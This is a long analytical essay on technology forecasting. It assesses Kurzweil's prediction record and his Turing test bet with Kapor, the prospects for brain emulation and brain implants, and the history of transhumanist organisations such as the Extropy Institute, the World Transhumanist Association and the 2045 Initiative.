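Even a correct prediction may show little foresight if others had already made it. Kurzweil's admirers often praise him for writing in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. About two million people had internet access that year, compared with 124 million in 2000. But IEEE Spectrum points out that by 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals of Minitel, a national network on which they could buy train tickets, look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Armstrong ignored originality when he scored the predictions, because many ideas look obvious once they have come true. This makes the scoring more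 consistent, but the percentages don't measure how hard the predictions were to make.

### Was he right but ten years early?

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019, so he is right about the future but a decade early. This description fits phone translation and voice assistants, but not intelligent roads. The driverless taxis operating in several cities in 2026 rely on sensors and software in the car and drive on ordinary roads.

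Another possibility is that everything takes twice as long as he expects. The 2009 predictions don't show which explanation is right, because he made them ten years ahead and they should come true in about 2019 either way. His 2019 predictions should mostly come true by 2029 if he is always ten years early, and by 2039 if everything takes twice as long. The same corrections would move his forecast of human-level machines from 2029 to 2039 or 2059.

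Neither correction seems to fit every field. Virtual reality is far behind his schedule and nanotube computers may never arrive, but language software has improved so quickly that several heads of AI companies think he was too cautious. His errors vary so much between fields that his record in one is a poor guide to how far off his dates will be in another.

A better score in 2029 would also be weaker evidence of Kurzweil's forecasting skill than it seems. Most of the predictions are about technologies that people will keep using once they have them, so more of them will tend to come true over time, whoever made them. Some may also come true for reasons other than the ones Kurzweil had in mind. He expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. Both predictions were false that year but became true for a while in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. They counted as failures because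 Armstrong had asked his volunteers to judge the world of 2019.

Kurzweil took up forecasting to get the timing of new products right, so being ten years early is a serious fault by his own standard. IEEE Spectrum notes that anyone who set out in the 1990s to sell products that depended on computerised drivers or widespread real-time speech translation could have been in trouble.

### Compared with whom?

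Armstrong judged Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself. He argued that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, because a detailed prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. After the 2020 study, he added that most people's predictions from 1999 would probably have been a lot worse.

This is plausible, but neither study tested it. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* asked what the chance rate was, and Armstrong admitted that his remark was a subjective impression. Comparing Kurzweil's predictions with random statements about the future would be useless, since any adult could beat those. A high percentage isn't impressive in itself. By 2022 the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, largely by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Someone who makes only safe predictions should score far higher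 than Kurzweil, but their predictions may be less useful.

One reader suggested showing a forecaster's new predictions to ordinary people, recording which ones they agree with, and comparing the results ten years later. Another remembered that while still at school he had marked in his copy of the 1999 book whether he agreed with each prediction. This kind of comparison would be better than guessing how many predictions would come true by chance, but it would underrate Kurzweil, because it is easier to agree with an idea than to think of it.

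A fair comparison would need other people's predictions for 2009, written in about 1999 and in similar detail. These people should include engineers and managers at technology companies, because new products can take four years or more to develop, and an inventor like Kurzweil knew about some of the technology of 2009 long before the public did. The judges should not know who wrote each prediction. They might also be too ready to agree with confident statements. To check this, an experimenter could show half of them each prediction in reverse, for example that cables are not disappearing. If 60% of each half accepted the version they saw, that would show that the judges were too ready to agree.

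### The bet on 2029

None of these scores tests Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029. They concern shorter forecasts, many of them about gadgets, and he could have a poor record on those and still be right about 2029, or the reverse. His bet with Mitchell Kapor does test it, at least by his own definition of human-level intelligence. Kurzweil (2002) sets out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*:

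1. A committee chooses three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. One member represents Kurzweil's side, one represents Kapor's, and those two choose the third.
2. Each judge questions the computer and the three people by text message for two hours each. That makes eight hours for each judge and 24 hours in all.
3. The contestants try to seem as human as possible, and they may invent their life stories.
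4. Each judge decides whether each contestant is a human or a machine, then ranks all four from least to most human.
5. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking makes the test much harder, because a computer could persuade every judge that it was human and still fail if they all ranked it the least human of the four. The rules also exclude people who have enhanced their intelligence with machines, since Kurzweil could otherwise win because the human contestants had become partly artificial. He can call for a test before 2029 if he raises the money for it. Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of that year. The winner chooses a charity to receive the stake.

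Claims that a computer has passed "the Turing test" usually refer to a much easier test. In 2014, a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy fooled a third of its judges. Kurzweil tried it himself, found it lacking and posted the transcript. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

The 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't settle the bet. The conversations lasted five minutes, whereas Kapor's judges would have two hours to catch the machine forgetting something, contradicting itself or failing to learn. The participants also only had to choose between one person and one machine. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a prediction market about a stricter test, pointed out that the judges would have done better by guessing at random, since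 they would then have picked the machine only half the time. They must have relied on signs of humanity that GPT-4.5 imitated more convincingly than real people displayed them. Judges who knew how language models behave could learn to ignore those signs.

Forecasters nevertheless favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus users about the bet, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a similar question, about a long test with well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, the median forecast was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds by the end of 2029. Either forecasters think the bet's rules are easier to satisfy, or the two groups of forecasters disagree.

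Kurzweil has prepared a defence in case he narrowly loses. In a film he made about the singularity, an artificial woman called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil argues that his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. His argument is reasonable, since four years would be a small error in a forecast made 30 years ahead. But Kapor would still be right, because he bet only that no machine would pass by 2029.

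## Forecasts that people will merge with machines

Kurzweil now expects people to reach the singularity in 2045 by merging with machines. Forecasters have proposed doing this by copying a brain into a computer, sending tiny devices into the brain through its blood vessels, or surgically implanting electrodes. As of 2026, only electrodes connect people's brains to computers, mostly in patients trying to regain movement or speech.

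### Copying a brain into a computer

In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon moving a patient's mind into a computer in a single operation, with the patient awake. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that behaves like it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If he notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the whole mind is running on the computer. The operation requires more than human skill, so on Moravec's timetable it could not happen before the arrival of human-level machines, which he expected by about 2028.

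Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom treated the idea as an engineering problem in a 2008 roadmap for "whole brain emulation". An emulation reproduces the brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

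The roadmap assumes that below some level of detail, a simplified model of the brain will do. Nobody knows which level that is. Most experts at a workshop for the roadmap put it somewhere between the firing of neurons and the chemistry inside them, which would require scanning the brain at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The computing power needed varies enormously with the level:

| Detail in the model | Operations per second | Earliest year a $1 million computer could run it |
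|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

The earlier years are based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later ones on the trend for ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if modelling the brain's electrical activity was enough, emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulating simple mammals one or two decades before that.

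The 2019 date was too early. Spent on the leading consumer graphics card of 2025, $1 million buys about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, a twentieth of what the simplest model requires. But if computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, $1 million will buy enough in about 2031, well before 2042. These figures are theoretical top speeds, and Zanichelli and colleagues think memory and the links between chips are now tighter limits than raw speed.

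*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) considers three requirements for brain emulation besides computing power: a large enough budget, a way to scan a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg drew random values for each from ranges he considered plausible and repeated this 100,000 times. If emulation ever arrives, the model gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2064 and a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040. Using a different set of past computer prices raised the chance before 2040 to 10%. Sandberg warned that the results largely combined his own guesses.

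In 56% of Sandberg's scenarios, computing power was the last requirement to be met. Later experience points instead to a shortage of biological data. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the main difficulty is getting enough of it to set the model's parameters. Researchers can record about a million of a mouse's neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second, nearly a million times as many.

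Researchers have made much more progress with small animals:

| Animal | Neurons in the nervous system or brain | Wiring mapped down to individual connections | Activity recorded or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Ten complete maps | About half the neurons recorded at once |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete maps of a male and a female brain | Model of the whole brain reproduces some feeding and grooming responses |
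| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 80% of the brain recorded |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Whole cortex simulated at rest |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | All neurons simulated, with guessed connections |

The last two simulations are further from uploading than they sound. The mouse cortex ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025), but nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse's brain. For the human simulation, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to run about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. Schons notes that the researchers estimated the connections from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse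 to show a single neuron, and gave each neuron about a tenth to a fifth of the connections it should have.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fruit fly, and its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a real one. In its announcement, Eon Systems (2026) promised that a successful upload of a person "should feel like you". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that the company had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body. Neuroscientists asked how the simulated brain controlled the body, since the model seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and whether the simulated brain showed the patterns of activity associated with working memory. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed criteria for such claims. The 2008 roadmap had suggested that someone familiar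 with a particular animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation. Eon's generic fly, which walks and grooms itself, falls well short of that criterion.

Schons expects a good emulation of a fruit fly or a young fish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is a mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He adds that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it as late as the 2090s. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so even if he is right about the 2040s, the first human emulation would not be a copy of a particular person.

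### Devices in the blood vessels

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines without surgery. He says that in the 2030s "nanobots" will enter the brain through its capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, and connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud. He thinks the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, handle the most abstract ideas, so adding artificial layers should allow thoughts more abstract than any person can have now. In his 2024 book he predicts that by the time this happens, the artificial part of the mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and much more by 2045.

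Such a device would have to fit through a vessel less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide, get close enough to particular neurons to detect and trigger their signals, and exchange data with a computer outside the skull. It would also need power, but would have to avoid heating the surrounding tissue. A great many of these devices would have to work together. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), Kurzweil's merger requires an interface with between a few million and a few tens of millions of channels, each carrying a separate signal.

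Nobody has publicly shown a device that does all this, even in an animal. The nearest result came in 2025, when a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices through the bloodstream to an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers powered them with infrared light to stimulate nearby neurons. This is good evidence that electronics can reach the brain without surgery. But the devices went to inflamed tissue, not to chosen neurons, and they did not send the brain's signals back out.

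Devices that can compute are still much too big to fit through a capillary. In late 2025, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described a swimming robot with its own computer. The robot measured about 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres, which is more than 20 times too wide.

Kurzweil's forecast for the 2030s has until the end of 2039 to come true. That leaves 13 years to invent the device, test it in animals and get permission to put it in people. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, took more than seven years from its founding to its first human patient, even though other researchers had been putting electrodes in people's brains long before it started.

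### Implanted electrodes

An implanted brain-computer interface picks up electrical signals from neurons, and software learns which signals go with which intentions. A paralysed person imagines moving a hand, for example, and a cursor moves on a screen. Musk has said that he wants implants to let people keep up with AI, and he and his company have repeatedly given dates:

| Year of forecast | Forecast | Result |
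|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A product for severe brain injuries in about four years | Still in trials in early 2026 |
| 2017 | Use by people without disabilities in eight to ten years, or 2025 to 2027 | Trials still limited to patients in early 2026 |
| 2019 | First human patient by the end of 2020 | January 2024 |
| 2025 | More than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028 | 1,024 in the first implants |

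By January 2026 Neuralink had enrolled 21 people in its trials. The first, Noland Arbaugh, could control a cursor at up to eight bits per second, compared with about ten for the company's engineers using a mouse. He reached this speed even though most of the implant's threads had slipped out of place within weeks of the operation. Other groups have focused on speech. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis reported that a man with motor neurone disease could speak through a computer using 256 electrodes, with 97% of the words correct. He spoke at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation.

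These devices have changed their users' lives, but 1,024 channels is about a ten-thousandth of the ten million that Kurzweil's merger might need. Zanichelli and colleagues report that since 2008, researchers using electrodes have gone from recording a few hundred neurons at once to several thousand, roughly a tenfold increase in 17 years. At that rate, another ten-thousandfold increase would take 68 years. If Neuralink reached 25,000 channels in 2028 and kept up the pace needed to get there, it would pass ten million in about 2036. There is reason to doubt that it will, since the company's first patient came more than three years late.

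### "The Merge" and Merge Labs

Sam Altman defines merging so loosely that his forecast can hardly fail. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075. He thought it had already begun, because phones told people what to do and social media feeds determined how they felt. He wrote that it could end with electrodes in the brain, or with everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

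Altman considered a merge humanity's best hope. He thought that if people and superhuman AI remained separate species, both would want to be dominant and they would come into conflict. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in The Merge*, replied within days that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people with them. He also denied that the merge had started. Facts about phones could not settle that disagreement, because Altman had not described what would count as evidence that the merge had not started.

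Altman has kept to this gradual version. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this with his earlier essay, in which he suggested that humanity might fade away after creating digital intelligence.

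He also co-founded Merge Labs, which aims for a more literal merge. The company launched publicly in January 2026 with about $250 million from investors, including OpenAI. It aims to use molecules to connect with neurons and ultrasound to carry the signals, without implanting anything in brain tissue. It started as a research laboratory with no product, so it has no patients, channels or data rates to compare with Neuralink's.

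### Would an implant extend thought?

Today's implants mostly read signals the brain already produces to control the body. Extending someone's thinking would also require sending the neocortex signals it could use as ideas, which nobody knows how to do. Even a perfect link might not help much. In 2024 the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at only about ten bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. If the limit lies in the brain rather than the fingers, a person with an implant would communicate no faster than someone with a telephone.

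Kurzweil could answer that the brain can learn to use unfamiliar signals. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, have restored some hearing to hundreds of thousands of deaf people with only about 20 electrodes each. But these implants replace a sense, and the brain already has regions that interpret sound. Kurzweil could also say that the thinking in his extra layers would happen outside the skull, where the ten-bit limit would not apply. If most of the thinking happens in the cloud and little of it reaches the person, though, the arrangement looks much like using an AI system on a phone.

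Surgery is another obstacle. A paralyzed person may reasonably accept the risks of bleeding, infection and device failure, but a healthy person would need a large benefit to accept them. Merge Labs and Kurzweil both hope to avoid surgery by using technology that doesn't exist yet.

The usual objection to uploading is that the copy would be someone else. If a scanner left the original brain unharmed, two people would remember the same childhood, and the one in the original body would still die. Moravec replied that a person is a pattern, not a particular piece of matter, and that his layer-by-layer operation would preserve the pattern without any break in consciousness. But a computer could run a second copy of the same program, and the two copies couldn't both be the original patient. Current scanning methods also don't allow a gradual transfer, because researchers have to preserve and slice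 a dead brain.

A practical version of the problem would remain even if philosophers accepted Moravec's view. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay written with the help of an AI model, points out that most models of the brain leave out learning, so an emulation based on them could behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. To do so for longer, it would need the rules by which the brain's connections change over hours and days. These rules seem delicate, since small chemical changes from drugs or lost sleep can alter memory and mood. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out much like the original person and then become less like them over time.

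### Why merging could fail when machines succeed

Companies built the leading AI systems without copying the brain, connecting anything to it or waiting for people to recover from surgery. Merging requires all the machine progress that Kurzweil forecasts and an interface, so it can't be more likely than either. If someone gives human-level machines by 2029 a 90% chance, and a working interface by 2045 a 30% chance if those machines arrive, the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. If the machines did arrive by 2029, that chance would rise only to 30%.

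Progress in AI could even reduce the demand for merging, because people who can get what they want by talking to an AI system have less reason to put a device in their heads, unless they share Altman's fear of being left behind.

The best reason to expect merging soon after human-level AI is that the AI could do the research. The 2026 essay argues that superintelligent machines would quickly solve the software problems but would still need to prepare tissue, build thousands of microscopes and test the method on mice. It estimates that a human emulation would take about six months if almost everything goes right, and more realistically over a year. Schons is more doubtful, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by the speed of chemical processes. Brain implants for healthy people would face a further delay, because faster research can't shorten the ten years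 needed to find out whether a device stays safe for that long.

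## Extropians and transhumanist associations

Many of the keenest readers of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the body and mind. From about 1990 they founded institutes and associations. Fewer of these groups formed to await the singularity than critics sometimes imply.

### What would count as influence

Founders who cite a forecast in their first documents have at least read it, though they might have founded the same organisation without it. A name or timetable based on the forecast date is better evidence of influence, because it commits the organisation publicly and will embarrass it if the date is wrong. The best evidence is a change of plans after the forecast changed, because people who expect superhuman machines in ten years should spend their money differently from people who expect them in sixty.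 If an organisation changes nothing when the date moves, the date probably wasn't influencing its decisions.

These checks can miss something, since members may have joined because of a date that the founders never endorsed.

The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who taught in New York in the 1960s, changed his name to FM-2030, hoping to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030, according to the Critical Posthumanism Network. He died in 2000, and a cryonics organisation froze his body in the hope that future doctors could revive him.

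### The Extropy Institute

Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with Tom Bell. Bell had coined "extropy" as an opposite of entropy, and More used it for a system's intelligence, order and capacity to improve. An institute followed, in 1990 by its own account or in 1992 according to Nick Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005). It opened an email list in 1991 and held conferences from 1994. When The Observer (1995) profiled the Extropians, they had T-shirts, a special handshake, the greeting "Upward and Outward!" and a habit of changing their names, as More, born Max O'Connor, had done.

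The institute's central text, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), contains no forecast date. More wrote that the document "deliberately does not specify particular beliefs, technologies, or conclusions". Its seven principles include "Perpetual Progress", "Self-Transformation" and "Rational Thinking". More came closest to a forecast when he wrote that "the coming years and decades" would bring enormous change. He listed 15 developments that would speed up this change, with artificial intelligence tenth, after genetic engineering and virtual reality.

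In the reading list at the end, More put Moravec's *Mind Children* among the ten books he thought would best introduce the Extropian outlook, although he warned that listing a book did not imply full agreement with it. He listed Vinge only under fiction, with two stories. One of them, "The Ungoverned", is about a society without a government, which would have appealed to the Extropians whatever they thought of the singularity. In the 1995 version of the principles, More also included uploading, an idea that Moravec had done much to popularise, among the long-term ways to conquer death.

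The magazine covered these ideas in more detail. A summary of More's *Extropy collection* includes the claim that accurately simulating a brain would take about 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹⁸ bits of memory. Kurzweil later used the same figure for computing power. The collection also covers how societies might stay stable after a singularity.

Some leading Extropians doubted Vinge's forecast of a singularity. In 1998 More, Robin Hanson, Bostrom and others published a critical discussion of it, which More and Vita-More later reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*. More argued that even superhuman intelligence would face economic and political obstacles, so change would come as a surge rather than a sudden break. Hanson had already used the magazine to propose markets in which people would bet on disputed scientific questions, so that those who were confident and wrong would lose money.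 The publication of this proposal suggests that the movement did not depend on an article of faith.

Others on the email list thought the Extropians weren't taking the singularity seriously enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined the list after leaving school, found its members under-ambitious because he wanted the singularity as soon as possible, according to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*. An Extropian called Mark Plus had coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the singularity. In 2000 Yudkowsky redefined it as someone who works to bring the singularity about, and co-founded the Singularity Institute to do so.

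The principles in Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* depend on a singularity being possible, whereas More could keep all seven of his if it were proved impossible. Yudkowsky expected "a madhouse" when the singularity began in public, because everyone who took it seriously would try to affect it.

### Why the institute closed

By 2004 the Extropy Institute's work was mainly political. It held an online summit against the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence it is safe. In *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release*, the institute promised a reply to the principle and a statement to counter *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council. More's alternative, the "proactionary principle", put more weight on the freedom to experiment.

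The board voted unanimously to close the institute in 2006. Its president, Natasha Vita-More, told members in *Next Steps* that the board considered the institute's mission "essentially completed". She described that mission as bringing "great minds together to incubate ideas about emerging technologies, life extension and the future". She did not mention any forecasts.

Sympathisers read the announcement differently. History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) put the word "victory" in quotation marks. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* dated the institute's real end to a few years earlier, when it became clear that the institute would not try to expand as the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had done.

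When the Extropy Institute closed in 2006, it declared its work finished. That made sense for a discussion club whose subjects had become respectable and whose members had other places to meet, but hardly for a group that existed to prepare for superhuman machines by 2030. The closure is therefore good evidence that the institute never planned its work around Vinge's date. It influenced later forecasting through the people it introduced to one another. The regulars on its mailing list included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Anders Sandberg, who went on to forecast mind uploading.

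### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998. They wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views that academics would take more seriously. Bostrom admits that critics had seen "cultishness" in some earlier groups. Pearce's hopes were quite different from Bostrom's. He wanted to abolish suffering in people and animals, first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering. This programme could succeed without any advance in artificial intelligence.

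Bostrom used forecasts to introduce the movement. His *What is Transhumanism?* (1998) begins with the claim that futurists and politicians wrongly treat human nature as fixed. A repost, *What is transhumanism* (2013), lists superintelligent machines first among possibilities that sound like science fiction. It cites Bostrom's own 1998 paper and Moravec for the view that both hardware and software might exist within the first few decades of the twenty-first century. The next possibility it lists is lifelong happiness through changes to the brain's pleasure centres, which was Pearce's project.

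The association's two founding documents were a declaration and a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ). The FAQ defined transhumanism as a movement that affirms "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition". In its 2003 edition, Bostrom described the singularity as a hypothetical event and credited Vinge with popularising the idea. The association took no position, and Bostrom wrote that transhumanists differed widely on how likely a singularity was, though nearly all who expected one thought it would happen in the 21st century.

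The declaration contains no date and does not mention the singularity. An early version opened by predicting, without qualification, that technology would radically change humanity. The March 2009 version says only that humanity "stands to be profoundly affected", and its signatories "envision the possibility" of overcoming ageing, mental limitations and "our confinement to planet Earth". It also puts much more emphasis on danger, warning of the loss of "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable" and making it an urgent priority to reduce existential risks, those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

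The programme did change, but a new forecast date doesn't seem to have been the cause. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More says that early transhumanists had concentrated on persuading people that radical technologies were plausible, and that once more people accepted this, they could pay more attention to the dangers. He also mentions a widely read 2000 article in which the computer scientist Bill Joy argued for giving up some research on AI, genetics and nanotechnology.

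By the mid-2000s the World Transhumanist Association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Volunteers did all its work, which included running local groups, an annual conference and an online journal. The association later renamed itself Humanity+, and it became the movement's main general organisation after the Extropy Institute closed.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied existential risks of many kinds, including pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The institute produced and criticized forecasts, but these were more a part of its work than the reason it was founded. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation there, and Armstrong began scoring Kurzweil's predictions while on its staff. The institute closed in April 2024, after the university's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring or raising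 money for several years.

### What to do if the date is uncertain

Transhumanists disagreed about whether to expect a singularity. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that some thought it likely, while others thought AI would probably never cause a very sudden change. Among those who expected one, More distinguishes people who expect a single jump when superintelligence arrives from people who expect continuous acceleration as computing power grows. He writes that other transhumanists expect progress to speed up and slow down at different times in different fields.

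Transhumanists' forecasts of machine intelligence affected what they thought worth doing. Suppose a transhumanist in 2005 was deciding whether to spend the next twenty years campaigning for research on ageing. If superhuman machines were coming by 2030, they might solve ageing themselves or kill everyone, and either way the campaign would matter little. If the machines were a century away, medical research was probably her only chance of living to see them.

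More argued that no specific predictions are "essential to transhumanism", although he accepted that it depends on a general expectation of technological progress. He considered it an understandable mistake to think otherwise, because Kurzweil is so well known. Bostrom argued that technologies that already existed or seemed close, such as genetic testing of embryos, prosthetics and drugs that improve memory, were enough to justify the movement. He also thought that the more radical possibilities deserved serious attention even if the chance of their arriving soon was "quite small", because the effects would be so extreme. This argument doesn't depend on Kurzweil's 2045 or any other year, but it also doesn't help anyone choose between campaigns that would produce results in five years and those that would take fifty.

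James Hughes, a sociologist who became the WTA's secretary, favoured political work. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* he argued that governments should make enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone, and that individuals should control their own bodies. The early Extropians had mostly been libertarians. More's 1995 principles included "Spontaneous Order" and praised the free market as its embodiment. His 1998 revision was political, replacing this principle with "Open Society", which leaves room for more kinds of government.

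### The 2045 Initiative

In February 2011 the Russian internet entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded Russia 2045, an organisation that built its name and programme around that year. Its aim was to move human minds into artificial bodies. Kurzweil, whose date for the singularity is also 2045, spoke at the group's second congress. He expects tiny devices to extend the brain, whereas Itskov planned to put the brain in a robot first and do without the brain later.

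Socrates (2012), in *2045*, a post on the Singularity Weblog, reproduces the timetable that accompanied a video manifesto:

| Planned date | Stage | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | A robot copy of a person, controlled by thought and "as popular as a car" | Missed, though paralysed volunteers have moved robotic arms with brain implants |
| 2020 | Household androids and flying cars in testing | Partly met, since companies were testing flying cars by then |
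| 2020–2025 | A living human brain transplanted into a robot body | Missed |
| 2025 | Robots that transmit all five senses to their operators | Missed |
| 2035 | First successful transfer of a personality | Still open |
| 2040–2050 | Bodies made of nanorobots, and hologram bodies | Still open |

Itskov gave no calculation for any of these dates. He wanted to be immortal by 2045 and worked backwards from that year to set a date for each stage. Missing the target date for the brain transplant doesn't strictly rule out a mind transfer in 2035, because copying a mind wouldn't require keeping the old brain alive in a robot. But 2035 is more than a decade earlier than even Schons's optimistic estimate for emulating a human brain.

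The organisation held its first congress in Moscow in February 2012. That summer Itskov wrote to billionaires asking them to fund "cybernetic immortality", which he said could free them from "disease, old age and even death". According to Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012), the initiative claimed to have hired 30 scientists and was opening an office in San Francisco. No billionaire had publicly funded the project when Digital Trends published *How one Russian millionaire wants to save the world … with immortal cyborgs*.

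Itskov then turned to investors for funding. Dillow (2013), in *How would you like to invest in immortality*, reports that Itskov planned a company to pay for the research, and that early investors would be first in line for the technology, which he still expected in the 2040s.

Itskov held the second congress in New York in June 2013, after which the publicity faded. *How Long Is Immortality?*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, which is critical of human enhancement, reports finding a website that claimed 33,816 members and no sign of a third congress. In a 2016 BBC documentary, quoted in MDWiki's *Dmitry Itskov*, Itskov was still describing the same "ultimate goal". The target date gave the 2045 Initiative a name, a timetable and a great deal of press coverage, but did not bring it the money or the science.

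### Is it a religion?

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which believers feel trapped in a flawed world and expect a radically better one soon, where they will live in new, perfected bodies. In Geraci's account, uploading replaces resurrection, and evolution or accelerating technology replaces God.

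The 2045 Initiative's timetable ends with an "era of neohumanity" whose people put "spiritual self-improvement" first and find war unacceptable. In their principles of August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, the Extropians looked forward to "infinite existence".

More agrees that transhumanism can serve some of the functions of a religion, such as giving life a direction, but denies that it involves faith or anything supernatural. He also denies that transhumanists long for paradise, arguing that they want endless improvement rather than a perfect final state. He claims that, except possibly in Pearce's work, a reader would have to "search far and wide" for any hint of utopia in transhumanist writing, but Itskov's manifesto is an easy counterexample.

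More's best reply is in the 1998 principles, where he defines faith in a better future as confidence that some external force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, will solve our problems. He thought such faith made people passive, and wanted Extropians to rely on their own efforts. This defends the Extropians, but it puts him closer to Geraci than he may have intended, because someone who passively waits for a superintelligence to end death also trusts in an external force.

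Hughes, himself a transhumanist, examined the same problem in a 2008 essay on millennialism, the expectation that a sudden transformation will bring a perfected world. He thought singularitarians were prone to its usual errors, including fatalism and the belief that a small chosen group will decide everyone's fate. But he also argued that millennial hopes can motivate people to act against real dangers, so he wanted transhumanists to keep those hopes while watching for the errors.

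The comparison with religion gives a reason to check how believers react when a date passes, since people who hold a date for emotional reasons will tend to reinterpret it. The Extropy Institute and the WTA can't be checked this way because they never set a date. The comparison doesn't show whether a forecast is accurate, since a prediction can satisfy a religious longing and still come true.

### Eugenics and money

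The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher case in a 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", their name for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements descend from early twentieth-century eugenics and share members, funders and a vision of utopia through AGI. They think this vision helps explain why companies are racing to build AGI, which they consider too poorly defined to test for safety, instead of tools with a clear purpose.

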